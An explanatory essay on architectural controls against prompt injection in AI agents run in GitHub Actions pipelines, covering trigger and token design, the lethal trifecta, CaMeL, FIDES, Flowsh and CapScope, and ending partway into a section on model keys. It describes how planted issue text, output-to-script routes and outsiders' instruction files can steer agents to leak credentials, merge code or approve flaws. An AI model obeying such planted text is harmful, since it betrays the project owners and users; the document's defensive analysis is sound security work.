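# Architectural controls against prompt injection in automated developer workflows

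## How outside text reaches an agent that holds credentials

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads, written so that the system follows it as an instruction. It has become a practical problem for software projects because many now run AI agents in the automated pipelines that test, review and publish their code. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or the interface of GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source development. Agents in these pipelines label bug reports, review proposed changes and repair failed builds. To do this, they must read text that any stranger can write, often on machines that hold the project's credentials.

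Training a model to refuse planted instructions helps, but the model may still fail to refuse them on a given run. Architectural controls are limits that other software, or a person, enforces regardless of what the model does. Where developers can place these limits depends on how their pipelines work.

### Workflows, runners and credentials

A GitHub project keeps its files in a repository, which a small group of maintainers can change. Outsiders take part mainly by opening issues and pull requests. An issue is a public post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. A pull request is a request to the maintainers to merge changes that the outsider has made in a fork, which is their own copy of the repository.

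GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs workflows. GitHub defines a workflow as an automated procedure that maintainers describe in a file inside the repository. An event starts the workflow, such as a new issue, a new pull request, a change to the code or a scheduled time. A workflow consists of one or more jobs, which run in parallel unless one depends on another's result. Each job is a series of steps that run in order on one machine, called the runner. A step is either a short script or an "action", a packaged component that many projects reuse.

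The division into jobs matters for security because steps in the same job share a machine and its files, whereas separate jobs normally have separate machines. GitHub-hosted runners are new virtual machines, except for the smallest type, which is a container on a shared virtual machine. Projects that supply their own runners are responsible for cleaning up between jobs.

Two kinds of credential reach a runner, the repository token and secrets. The repository token is a temporary credential for acting on the repository, and maintainers can set its permissions for each workflow or job. GitHub creates a new token for every job and restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on a GitHub-hosted machine. To prevent accidental loops, GitHub does not let most events caused by the token start further workflows. Secrets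 are credentials that maintainers store for a workflow to use, such as a key for publishing the project's packages. A stolen secret can keep working long after the job ends. Running an agent usually adds at least one secret, because the harness needs a key for the model provider's paid API.

### Why GitHub treats two pull request triggers differently

GitHub has had to guard against untrusted contributors since long before agents arrived. When the `pull_request` trigger starts a workflow, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, which is the project's code with the proposed changes merged in. Someone who opens a pull request from a fork can therefore rewrite the workflow itself. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that, for this reason, such a run gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and may need a maintainer's approval.

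These precautions also blocked harmless tasks. A workflow with a read-only token cannot label or comment on a pull request from a fork, and GitHub (2021) said it added the `pull_request_target` trigger for this reason. For this trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. An outsider can start the run but cannot change the code it executes, so GitHub gives the run secrets and a token with write access.

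The arrangement is safe until a maintainer overrides it. Some workflows started by `pull_request_target` fetch the fork's branch and then build or test it, which runs a stranger's code alongside the project's secrets. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026) urge projects to disable such triggers wherever they can. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout action, which copies code onto the runner, that blocks the common ways of fetching a fork's branch in these workflows. GitHub also announced, in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), that it would block the trigger by default in public repositories, though owners can lift the block with an explicit policy.

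Agents make this scheme less protective in two ways. First, a project that wants an agent to review every outside pull request usually needs a model provider's key in the job. Because `pull_request` withholds that key from forks, projects have a reason to choose the riskier trigger. Second, the scheme doesn't cover issues. GitHub applies these restrictions only to `pull_request` and two related review events. An event such as a new issue runs the project's own workflow with its ordinary credentials, even though anyone can open an issue. That was reasonable when issues were only text for people to read, but once a workflow passes that text to an agent, a stranger can influence what happens on the runner without getting code onto it.

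### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness is the software around the model. A run is a loop in which the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns text that may include a request to use a tool. The harness checks any such request against its rules, executes it and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final message. The model only produces text, so it can affect the outside world only through the harness or a later program that uses the text.

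A language model receives the maintainers' instructions, a stranger's issue and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Harnesses mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the model learns this ranking from examples, and nothing in how it computes its output prevents a sentence in the issue from changing the next tool call. A programmer can send a database the query and the user's input separately, and the database will treat the input as a value even if it looks like a command, but language models have no separate channel with that guarantee.

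Wang, Hou and colleagues distinguish agentic workflow injection from script injection, an older attack on workflows, in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026). Script injection needs input that a shell or another interpreter will accept as valid code, and careful quoting can prevent it. Text planted for an agent does not have to be valid code, only meaningful to the agent. The researchers do not count a warning in the prompt, such as an order to ignore injection attempts, as a defense, because the warning is in the same natural-language context as the attack and enforces no boundary.

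### A workflow that labels issues

A small workflow that labels new issues can serve as the example throughout. A model chooses labels for each issue, and a script then applies them. Wang and colleagues, who also scanned public workflows for such weaknesses, simplified it from a file in `openai/codex`, the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

1. A user opens an issue, and the event starts the workflow. The setting `allow-users: "*"` lets the agent run no matter who the author is.
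2. The first job, `get-labels`, calls an action that runs Codex. The prompt asks the agent to choose labels for the issue and includes the full title and body.
3. The agent returns a final message, which should be a list of labels in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The workflow passes this message on as the job's output.
4. The second job, `apply-labels`, waits for the first. Its script extracts the labels from the message and adds each one to the issue with GitHub's command-line tool.

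Outside text can do damage here by two routes. The direct route, which Wang and colleagues call "Prompt-to-Agent", runs through step 2, where the stranger's title and body enter the prompt next to the maintainers' instructions. If the model follows instructions in the stranger's text, the agent's own tool calls change. The harm depends on what that job contains. An attacker can do far more through an agent with a shell, a key it can read and a token that can write than through one that can only return text.

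The output path ("Prompt-to-Script") runs through steps 3 and 4. The agent gives a wrong answer, and an ordinary script then acts on it with the authority of the second job. Even a language model with no tools can start an output path if a later step treats its answer as a decision.

In the labelling workflow, an attacker using this route can at most choose the labels. The script receives the agent's message as a variable and parses it as data, so a shell command inside it would not run. A wrong label is mostly a nuisance, but it is more serious if the project uses labels to mark approval, because a later workflow that checks for the label will find it. An attacker can do more through scripts that use the agent's message for riskier actions, such as pushing changes to the repository or calling GitHub's API.

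Planted text can enter a prompt through issue text, comments, pull request titles and descriptions, branch names and commit messages. An agent may also come across it in the files and web pages it opens while it works.

### Instruction files from an outsider's branch

Outside text can also reach the agent a third way, through an instruction file in the working folder. Many harnesses look there for a file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md and load it as trusted guidance from the project. Maintainers use these files to describe coding conventions or explain how to run the tests.

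An attacker cannot use this route against the current labelling workflow, because an issue brings no files into the repository. That would change if the maintainers extended the workflow to pull requests and had the job check out the proposed changes for the agent to examine. An outsider's branch could add an instruction file or alter the existing one. The checkout would put that version on the runner, and the harness would load it before the agent began examining the pull request. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which tests this route on live workflows, distinguishes the model's refusal of an instruction in a pull request description from the harness's loading of a file as authoritative. Once the harness has loaded the file, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote.

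GitHub's guidance on `pull_request_target` treats the step that runs the fetched code as the danger, since checkout alone executes nothing. That rule of thumb worked for conventional pipelines, but it is less reliable when the job includes an agent, because a plain English file can influence the agent without being executed. Under the safer `pull_request` trigger, the stored secrets are absent, but an outsider's instruction file can still distort the agent's review.

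### The attacker and the possible aims

From here on, the attacker is assumed to be anyone with a GitHub account. This person can open issues, write comments and submit pull requests from a fork, but cannot push to the project's main branch, edit its workflow files or settings, or look up its secrets. The attacker also does not control the runner, GitHub itself, the model provider or a maintainer's account. Wang and colleagues and Isbarov and colleagues both assume roughly this attacker. Isbarov and colleagues also assume that the pipeline is fully automatic, so an outside contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. The attacker only needs to redirect what the agent already has permission to do, without breaking any technical restriction on it.

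An attacker's most obvious target is the agent's credentials. In the labelling workflow, these are the repository token and the OpenAI key. Other workflows may also hold a publishing key, which a thief could use to send altered software to everyone who installs the project's packages. Some attackers would rather have the agent itself change files or merge a pull request. Others may want private data, but a public project's repository token gives access to little of it, so this aim matters more where maintainers have given the agent a broader credential.

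This kind of theft requires three things, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Two other kinds of attack do not need all three. In verdict manipulation, the injection makes an agent approve, overlook or misclassify something, such as a flaw in code the attacker submitted. No credential leaves the runner, and the agent might not call any unusual tools. An attacker may also want to run up a large bill, since the owner pays for every token the model processes.

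### Where four controls act

Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent reduces what a successful injection can steal or change. The labelling workflow already suits this approach, because only `apply-labels` needs permission to edit issues and `get-labels` can run with a read-only token. The split is a simple form of staged writes, in which the agent may only propose changes and a separate job checks and applies them after the agent has stopped. The example's script skips the check and applies whatever labels it finds, though it could first compare them with an approved list.

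Separating instructions from data means designing the system so that outside text can inform the agent's answer but not steer its actions. In the example, this control acts in step 2, where the title and body enter the prompt.

Confining the runner, the machine that runs `get-labels`, restricts the files, processes and network addresses available to the job. A network allowlist, which lets the job contact only listed outside addresses, could make a stolen key hard to send out. It would not stop a false label, because the label reaches the next job through the workflow's normal output.

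Confirmation requires someone to approve an action before it happens. A maintainer could approve each run before the agent sees the issue, or review the proposed labels before `apply-labels` begins. An author filter is a cruder control, set in advance, that starts the agent only for listed people or for accounts with a given standing in the project. The `allow-users` setting can provide this filter, but the asterisk in the example turns it off.

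### Attack success rate and utility

Tests of these controls mostly report two numbers, the attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a given test. If a tester opens 20 issues with planted text, each meant to extract the OpenAI key, and 3 succeed, the rate is 15 per cent. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the control in place, which here means the share of ordinary issues that still receive suitable labels. Both numbers are needed because switching the agent off would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but would also reduce utility to zero.

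Neither number means much without details of the test. An attempt that corrupts the labels without extracting the key counts as a success only if corrupting the labels was the goal. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks the tester tried. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test than a fixed set of old examples. Every success counts the same, whether the attacker obtains a token that can only read a public repository or a key that can publish its packages, so a control that greatly limits the damage may not change the rate.

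## Separating instructions from data: the designs and what they guarantee

A developer can mark the boundary between the maintainers' instructions and outside text and rely on the model to respect it. Or the developer can keep outside text away from the component that chooses tool calls. The second design can provide a real guarantee, though a narrower one than it first appears.

### Marking the boundary inside the prompt

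The simplest measure is to put the issue between delimiters and tell the model that everything between them is data. An attacker may guess a fixed delimiter and imitate it. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, a technique surveyed in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), therefore varies the separators and the layout of the prompt. Spotlighting transforms the outside text so that it no longer looks like an authoritative instruction. Other defences remind the model of the boundary.

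All of these, like training models to rank their sources, rely on the model to decide whether to follow planted text. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, includes a defence that marks untrusted passages. The paper describes this defence as purely structural, because the model still reads the same words in a different frame. The harness doesn't check the marks, so if the model follows the planted text anyway, the harness carries out the resulting tool call like any other.

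Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, gives some protection. However, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. It is therefore safer to design systems as if marking will sometimes fail.

### Six patterns, applied to issues and pull requests

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, puts the underlying assumption more bluntly, saying that anyone who gets text into a prompt should be assumed to control the whole output, including the tool calls. The paper's six patterns apply the rule by restricting the agent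 so that it can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

With an **action selector**, the model matches a request to an action on a fixed list and never sees what the action returns. Suppose a maintainer comments "mark this as a duplicate" and the model turns the comment into one of five prepared commands. The issue text never reaches the model, so a stranger who writes an issue cannot influence the model's choice. If the new issue is the request, as in the labelling workflow, the stranger can influence which action the model chooses but cannot add actions to the list.

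An agent that uses **plan then execute** commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. To review a pull request, it might plan to fetch the changed lines, write a review and post it. Text in those lines cannot add a step to merge the pull request, but it can still alter the review, which the model writes after reading them.

**Map-reduce** sends each piece of outside text to a separate model call that has no dangerous tools. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or a second model does after software checks their format. In a weekly triage of forty issues, for example, each call could give a yes-or-no answer on whether one issue reports a crash. Planted text in one issue can falsify that issue's answer but not the other thirty-nine. The pattern helps less with a single pull request, where one outsider may have written every changed file.

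*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the **dual model** pattern. A privileged model can use tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$SUMMARY`. To post a summary of an issue, the privileged model requests a comment containing `$SUMMARY`. The program inserts the stored text when the tool runs, so a stranger can still influence every word of the comment.

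**Code then execute** extends this idea by having the privileged model write a complete program, which can include loops and conditions, before anything reads the outside text. Whoever wrote that text can affect the values in the program but not its instructions.

**Context minimisation** removes text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. After one model call labels an issue, a second call could write a thank-you comment from the label alone. The issue's text could then affect the comment only through the choice of label.

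Nearly all of these designs still allow some outside influence, but the amount varies greatly. An attacker can do much less with a yes-or-no answer than with a free-text review.

### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which fixes a weakness in the dual model pattern. Willison (2025) retells the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

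CaMeL addresses this by recording the origin of every value. For the labelling workflow, its program might look like this:

```
issue = get_issue(issue_number)
label = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Choose a label for [issue]",
    output_schema=ProjectLabel
)
add_label(issue_number, label)
```

A run would go as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the maintainers' request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the issue.
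2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that executes the program, calls `get_issue` and stores the text with tags. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of tag, one for the sources of a value and one for who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the issue and returns a value of the required type. The interpreter knows that `label` came from `issue`, so the label counts as untrusted too.
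4. Before `add_label` runs, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, which is a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

For Bob's document, a policy could allow the message if the recipient is trusted and otherwise require the user's approval. The interpreter must set the tags rather than read them from the text, which can contain false claims about its origin. *SPILLWAY* (2026) mentions an attack that forges metadata this way and defeats most tested defences, but not CaMeL's strict policy.

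In an automated workflow, the trusted request is the maintainers' prompt, which is the same for every issue. Maintainers could therefore check the generated program once and reuse it, or write its few lines themselves and not use the privileged model.

CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so a plan that breaks a rule at its last step fails only after the earlier steps have run. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that merges a change before the tests have passed. If it finds one, it sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. To keep the search finite, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, which can make it reject some safe plans.

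### FIDES compares labels before each call

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses information-flow control, an older security technique that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other marks it as public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H, for high). The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to":

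T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Trusted data may enter an untrusted context, and public data may enter a secret one, but neither flow is allowed in reverse. When a model reads several inputs, its output gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above all of them. A prompt that combines the maintainers' instructions, labelled (T, L), with a stranger's issue, labelled (U, L), produces output labelled (U, L). If the prompt also contained a publishing key labelled (T, H), the output would be labelled (U, H). FIDES applies the label to the whole output because it cannot trace exactly which inputs influenced which words.

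FIDES compares these labels with a policy before each tool call. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. For a consequential tool, the integrity check is:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any)

The decision and every argument must therefore depend on trusted data alone. For confidentiality, a project can replace L and H with a set of permitted readers. If S is the set of people who may read an argument and R is the set who can see its destination, the check is:

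R ⊆ S

Everyone can read a comment on a public issue, so the agent could not put text there that only maintainers may see.

If an agent read the issue directly, its whole conversation would carry the label U, and every later consequential call would fail the integrity check. FIDES avoids this by storing such data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the variable's contents.

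The planning model can also fix the type of the answer. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy may allow an untrusted choice from a list to affect a consequential action but block untrusted free text from doing so. If the list has eight labels, an attacker who controls the choice has three bits of influence (log₂ 8 = 3).

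### Designs for agents that use a shell

A programmer can list a labelling agent's tool calls in advance. But coding agents usually need a shell, and the effects of a shell command are hard to predict from its text because the command may start other programs and open files it does not name.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, therefore track labels while the command runs. Their shell confines each command, records the files it opens and the network endpoints it contacts, and calculates a single label for the whole command c:

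ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)

Here f ranges over the files and e over the endpoints. The context is the agent's conversation so far, and the arguments are any hidden variables in the command. A file change or network request may go ahead if ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(destination). Flowsh keeps file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command ends, but it checks each network request before sending it, because a sent request can't be undone. If a check fails, Flowsh seeks approval.

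Under the paper's example policy, a command that has read untrusted text can still edit the working folder but not `.git/hooks`, which holds scripts that Git runs automatically. Flowsh blocks a network request only if the command has taken in both untrusted data and secret data that the recipient may not read. It also stores labels with the files, so a later session that opens an edited file inherits that file's label.

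These labels are coarse because opening a file counts as reading all of it and each network endpoint has only one label. Everything a command fetches from GitHub therefore gets the same label, whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. Labeling it all trusted would let injections through, but labeling it all untrusted would block some harmless work.

GitHub can make that distinction because it records who wrote each item. GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in Actions, includes an integrity filter with four levels (merged, approved, unapproved and none). GitHub says the minimum in public repositories is "approved" by default, and maintainers can name trusted users. According to GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*, the filter removes untrusted users' content from the agent's context before the run starts. This prevents the agent from following instructions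 in that content, but also from doing useful work with it. The triage example in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* labels new issues only from trusted contributors, so a person would still need to sort newcomers' reports.

CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev describe in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), lets the agent read untrusted text but fixes its permissions beforehand. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the project's file names, and proposes which paths the agent may read or change and which commands it may run. Ordinary code then validates the proposal and freezes it for the session. When the agent delegates work, each sub-agent receives only part of these permissions. In the paper's opening example, test output contains a planted instruction to change a signing key. The sub-agent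 that runs the tests reads this instruction but has no permission to edit source code, so the harness blocks the change.

Pull requests from outsiders complicate this scheme because an outsider can choose file names on the branch, and the call that sets the permissions reads those names. Bouras and colleagues excluded injection through file names from their evaluation.

### What must stay the same when only the outside text changes

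Suppose an agent handles the same task twice. The maintainers' request, the program, the trusted data and the models' random choices are identical, and only the text of the issue differs. If the planning model never sees that text, and the labels are correct, the following must stay the same:

- the tools that the agent calls and their order, provided that no branch in the program depends on the issue;
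- every argument that the program computes from trusted data alone, such as the issue number.

The following may differ:

- any argument that depends on the issue, such as the label;
- the path that the program takes at a branch whose condition depends on the issue;
- how far the run gets, since a policy may accept an argument in one run and refuse it in the other.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) limits the guarantee of dual model designs to cases where the quarantined model does not control part of the program's flow. If a program closes an issue whenever the quarantined model classifies it as spam, a stranger can get the issue closed but still cannot add a call that the program does not contain.

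*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a formal version of this property, known as non-interference, for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, the trusted parts of the results must match. Because a model's output can vary between runs, matching means that the possible results have the same probabilities. The theorem does not cover differences caused by runs that never finish. Programmers can mark an untrusted value as trusted only with an explicit `endorse` command, which a reviewer can search for.

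The guarantees for CaMeL and FIDES are weaker. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues show that its interpreter misses some information that a program reveals by not taking a branch. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. It covers secret data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They consider full non-interference too restrictive because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

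Dongol also rejects non-interference, because useful agents disclose some information by design. An assistant that sends its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting is doing its job, but it violates non-interference. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys instructions in outside text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would leak.

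By this standard, Dongol proves that it is enough to withdraw every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore it. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single tool call and that secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection. Under this restriction, an agent cannot read an email and then send a reply. Dongol's standard does not count this as a loss because the reference agent loses the same tools. The standard also covers only leaks, so it excludes injections that make the agent do something wrong without revealing anything. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, which is how an ordinary coding agent works.

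### Why a forged label survives

Suppose two reports describe the same crash, but one also contains text meant to make the model file it under "documentation". In both runs, the CaMeL program fetches the issue, queries the quarantined model and calls `add_label` with the same issue number but a different label. The attack succeeds even though the guarantee holds in full.

Maintainers cannot solve this by requiring a trusted label. The correct label depends on what the stranger wrote, so correct and forged labels are equally untrusted, and the strict FIDES check would reject both. If maintainers relax the check to accept correct labels, it will accept forged ones too. They can limit the choice with a list of permitted labels, which should leave out any label that marks approval, such as those named in the approval-labels setting of GitHub's integrity filter.

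An attacker often gains little from planted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices. Planted text can make it misclassify a file, but putting a real invoice in the file would have the same effect. A stranger could likewise get a wrong label by writing a misleading report. Code review is different. A competent reviewer should notice a flaw however the author describes the change, but planted text may persuade a model to report no problems. The model's verdict is also an untrusted value, so it can be wrong without violating the guarantee. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL explicitly excludes harms that text alone can cause. These harms become more serious as people act on more of what agents write.

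### "Fix the bug described in this issue"

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. In symbols, let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data are d. The task is data independent if:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

Labelling issues fits this idea well once the agent can pass a hidden answer to a tool, because the same three calls work for every issue. Fixing a reported bug does not, because the report determines which files the agent should open and what it should change. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that dual model designs cannot solve tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* finds no principled account of which of these tasks can be secured, and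 calls this the deepest open problem in the area.

A project could use a program with fixed outer steps to fetch the issue, have a quarantined model write a patch, run the tests and open a pull request. Instructions hidden in the issue could not add a step that publishes a package. But the patch is an untrusted value that is also code. It runs during the tests, and it reaches users if a maintainer merges it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked coding agent can write a harmful request into the code without sending the request itself. A control other than separation has to catch such code, such as confinement during the tests or careful review.

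In the same paper's safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts third-party code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of how to call the code, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent loses the original explanations and examples. Willison also doubts that the format is safe, since even a short method name could carry a harmful suggestion. The design suits programming interfaces better than bug reports, whose useful content is often a free-form account of what went wrong.

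CapScope would set permissions before letting the agent read the report. However, the request "fix the bug described in this issue" does not specify which part of the project is broken, and the call that sets the permissions cannot read the issue. It would have to allow edits to much of the source code or risk blocking the repair. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can misuse any permission its reader legitimately holds. Flowsh could protect selected files and stop secrets from leaving, but it would still allow changes in the working folder. Neither system can determine whether a permitted change to an ordinary source file is a repair or sabotage.

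### Instruction files that the harness trusts

The comparison between two runs assumed that all trusted data were the same. If a harness loads AGENTS.md as trusted guidance, two runs with different versions of the file break that assumption, so the guarantee does not apply and an outsider's version can change the plan itself. The proof is still correct, but the harness has mislabeled a file that outsiders can change as trusted.

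CapScope treats AGENTS.md as untrusted because any contributor to the repository can modify it. The agent may still follow the file, but the file cannot expand the agent's permissions. Flowsh gives a configurable default label to files without a stored one, including files from an earlier checkout step outside its control. If that default is "trusted", an outsider's instruction file becomes trusted.

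A pipeline could instead load instruction files only from the default branch, as GitHub does with the workflow file for `pull_request_target`. Reviewers would then need to review changes to AGENTS.md as carefully as changes to the workflow, because merging a change makes it trusted.

Even established instruction files can have unclear origins. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories and studied 6,145 agent configuration files. About 10 per cent were exact copies of files in independent repositories, and three-quarters of the matching pairs crossed organisational boundaries. Some projects therefore give trusted status to instructions that someone else wrote, although copying is not evidence of an attack.

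### Lost tasks and the work of writing policies

Separation reduces utility, and the controlled tests discussed later measure by how much. Some of the loss comes from the planning model's mistakes. Costa and colleagues found that it sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the integrity of its context. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less utility as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for losses caused by such mistakes, but better models would not help with the bug report, because even a perfect planner cannot choose steps that depend on text it is not allowed to see.

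Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead propose replacing the single general-purpose agent with narrower agents for particular jobs. This is convincing for labelling, which never needed a general-purpose agent with a shell and so loses almost nothing. But the restrictions remove much of what makes an agent useful for repairing code.

Writing and maintaining policies is also a burden, as CaMeL's designers admit in a passage Willison quotes. He adds that he struggles with such rules himself after two decades of working in application security. An overly strict policy also triggers approval requests, which nobody may be available to answer in an unattended pipeline.

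Later systems try to reduce this work. Costa and colleagues used three generic policies in their evaluation of FIDES. Flowsh users set labels for data and limits for destinations, without learning a general rule language. CapScope has a model draft the permissions for each task, although Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that the draft may be too broad or too narrow. Rules are also easier to write for repository workflows than for personal assistants, which have to handle whatever their users ask. A labelling workflow repeats one job, so its maintainers can write a short policy once and review it with the rest of the workflow.

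## Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent

An agent that has to read a bug report and decide what to do about it cannot be fully separated from the report's text, so planted text will sometimes steer it. Under the security rule of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task needs. Even if an attacker controls everything the agent does, the damage is then limited to what the agent's job can reach, plus whatever later jobs do with its output.

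If the job running the agent holds no publishing key, an attacker who hijacks that job cannot steal one from it, however the model behaves. The attacker can still influence the output that the job passes to later jobs, so those jobs need their own limits.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta, which he described in June 2025, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents theft of the private data. An agent that handles public issues has to read untrusted content, so its developers usually have to remove one of the other two.

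The trifecta test covers only data theft. An agent that can merge pull requests but has no access to private data passes the test, although a stranger might use prompt injection to make it merge malicious code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

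- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, with either a person approving its actions or another reliable check validating them. The merging agent has all three, because the repository is a sensitive system and a merge changes its state.

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". That combination can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to sensitive systems could only change things somewhere harmless, such as an isolated sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The rule holds under this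 definition, but developers have to decide which systems are sensitive, which is often the hard part of applying it.

Meta also warns that the rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A forged label seems to be one such result.

Both tests also treat each property as present or absent. Adding one of eight labels and merging a pull request both change state, but an attacker gains far more from the merge. The results depend, too, on what counts as the agent. In the labelling workflow, `get-labels` cannot edit anything, but the two jobs together read a stranger's text and change the issue. The tests are good for spotting dangerous combinations, but maintainers still have to work out how much power remains after they remove one.

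### Taking credentials out of the agent's job

**Token permissions** are the easiest place to start. For the two jobs of the labelling workflow, they could look like this:

```yaml
jobs:
  get-labels:
    permissions:
      contents: read
  apply-labels:
    needs: get-labels
    permissions:
      issues: write
```

If a job lists any permission, GitHub sets the unlisted ones to none. A job with no list uses the workflow or repository default, which may include write access, so it is safer to list each job's permissions explicitly. Permissions apply to the whole job, so if the agent and the labelling script shared one job, the agent could also edit issues.

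**Stored secrets** should stay out of any job that an outsider can start. A publishing key, for example, belongs in a release workflow that only maintainers can run. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub made rules for controlling who can start a workflow generally available in September. Administrators can list the people, roles, apps and events that may start one. The rules can target a single workflow file, so a project can restrict its release workflow to a few people and leave its tests open to every contributor.

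Putting the secret in a different step of the same job is not enough to keep it from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood*, on the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, describes everything in an Actions job as running in one trust domain by default. Credentials are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. An agent with a shell can look for them there even if the workflow never passed them to it.

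**Checkout credentials** are easy to miss because nobody passes them to the agent. GitHub's checkout action has traditionally left the repository token on the runner's disk so that later steps can run Git commands without logging in again. An agent that starts after the checkout can then read the token, even if the maintainers kept it out of the agent's environment. The setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this, and the tests on live pipelines discussed later measure how much it helps. The labelling workflow can avoid the problem by skipping the checkout, since it doesn't need the code to choose a label from an issue's text.

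Jobs that still need privileged access can use short-lived credentials instead of stored keys. A job first asks GitHub for a signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to. It then presents the statement to an outside service, such as a package registry, which checks it against the project's settings and returns a credential that expires within minutes. A project that publishes this way doesn't need a permanent publishing key, which could be stolen.

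When a credential is issued matters more than how long it lasts. A hijacked agent can use a credential within seconds, so even a fifteen-minute token gives little protection if it is issued while the agent is running. The workflow should request the credential in a later job, after the agent has stopped, and should deny the agent's job the `id-token: write` permission needed to request one. Even then, the later job may publish whatever the agent built, because this measure does not check the package.

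### Adding the model key outside the agent's container

The model provider's key is the awkward exception, because the harness needs it in the very job that reads strangers' issues.

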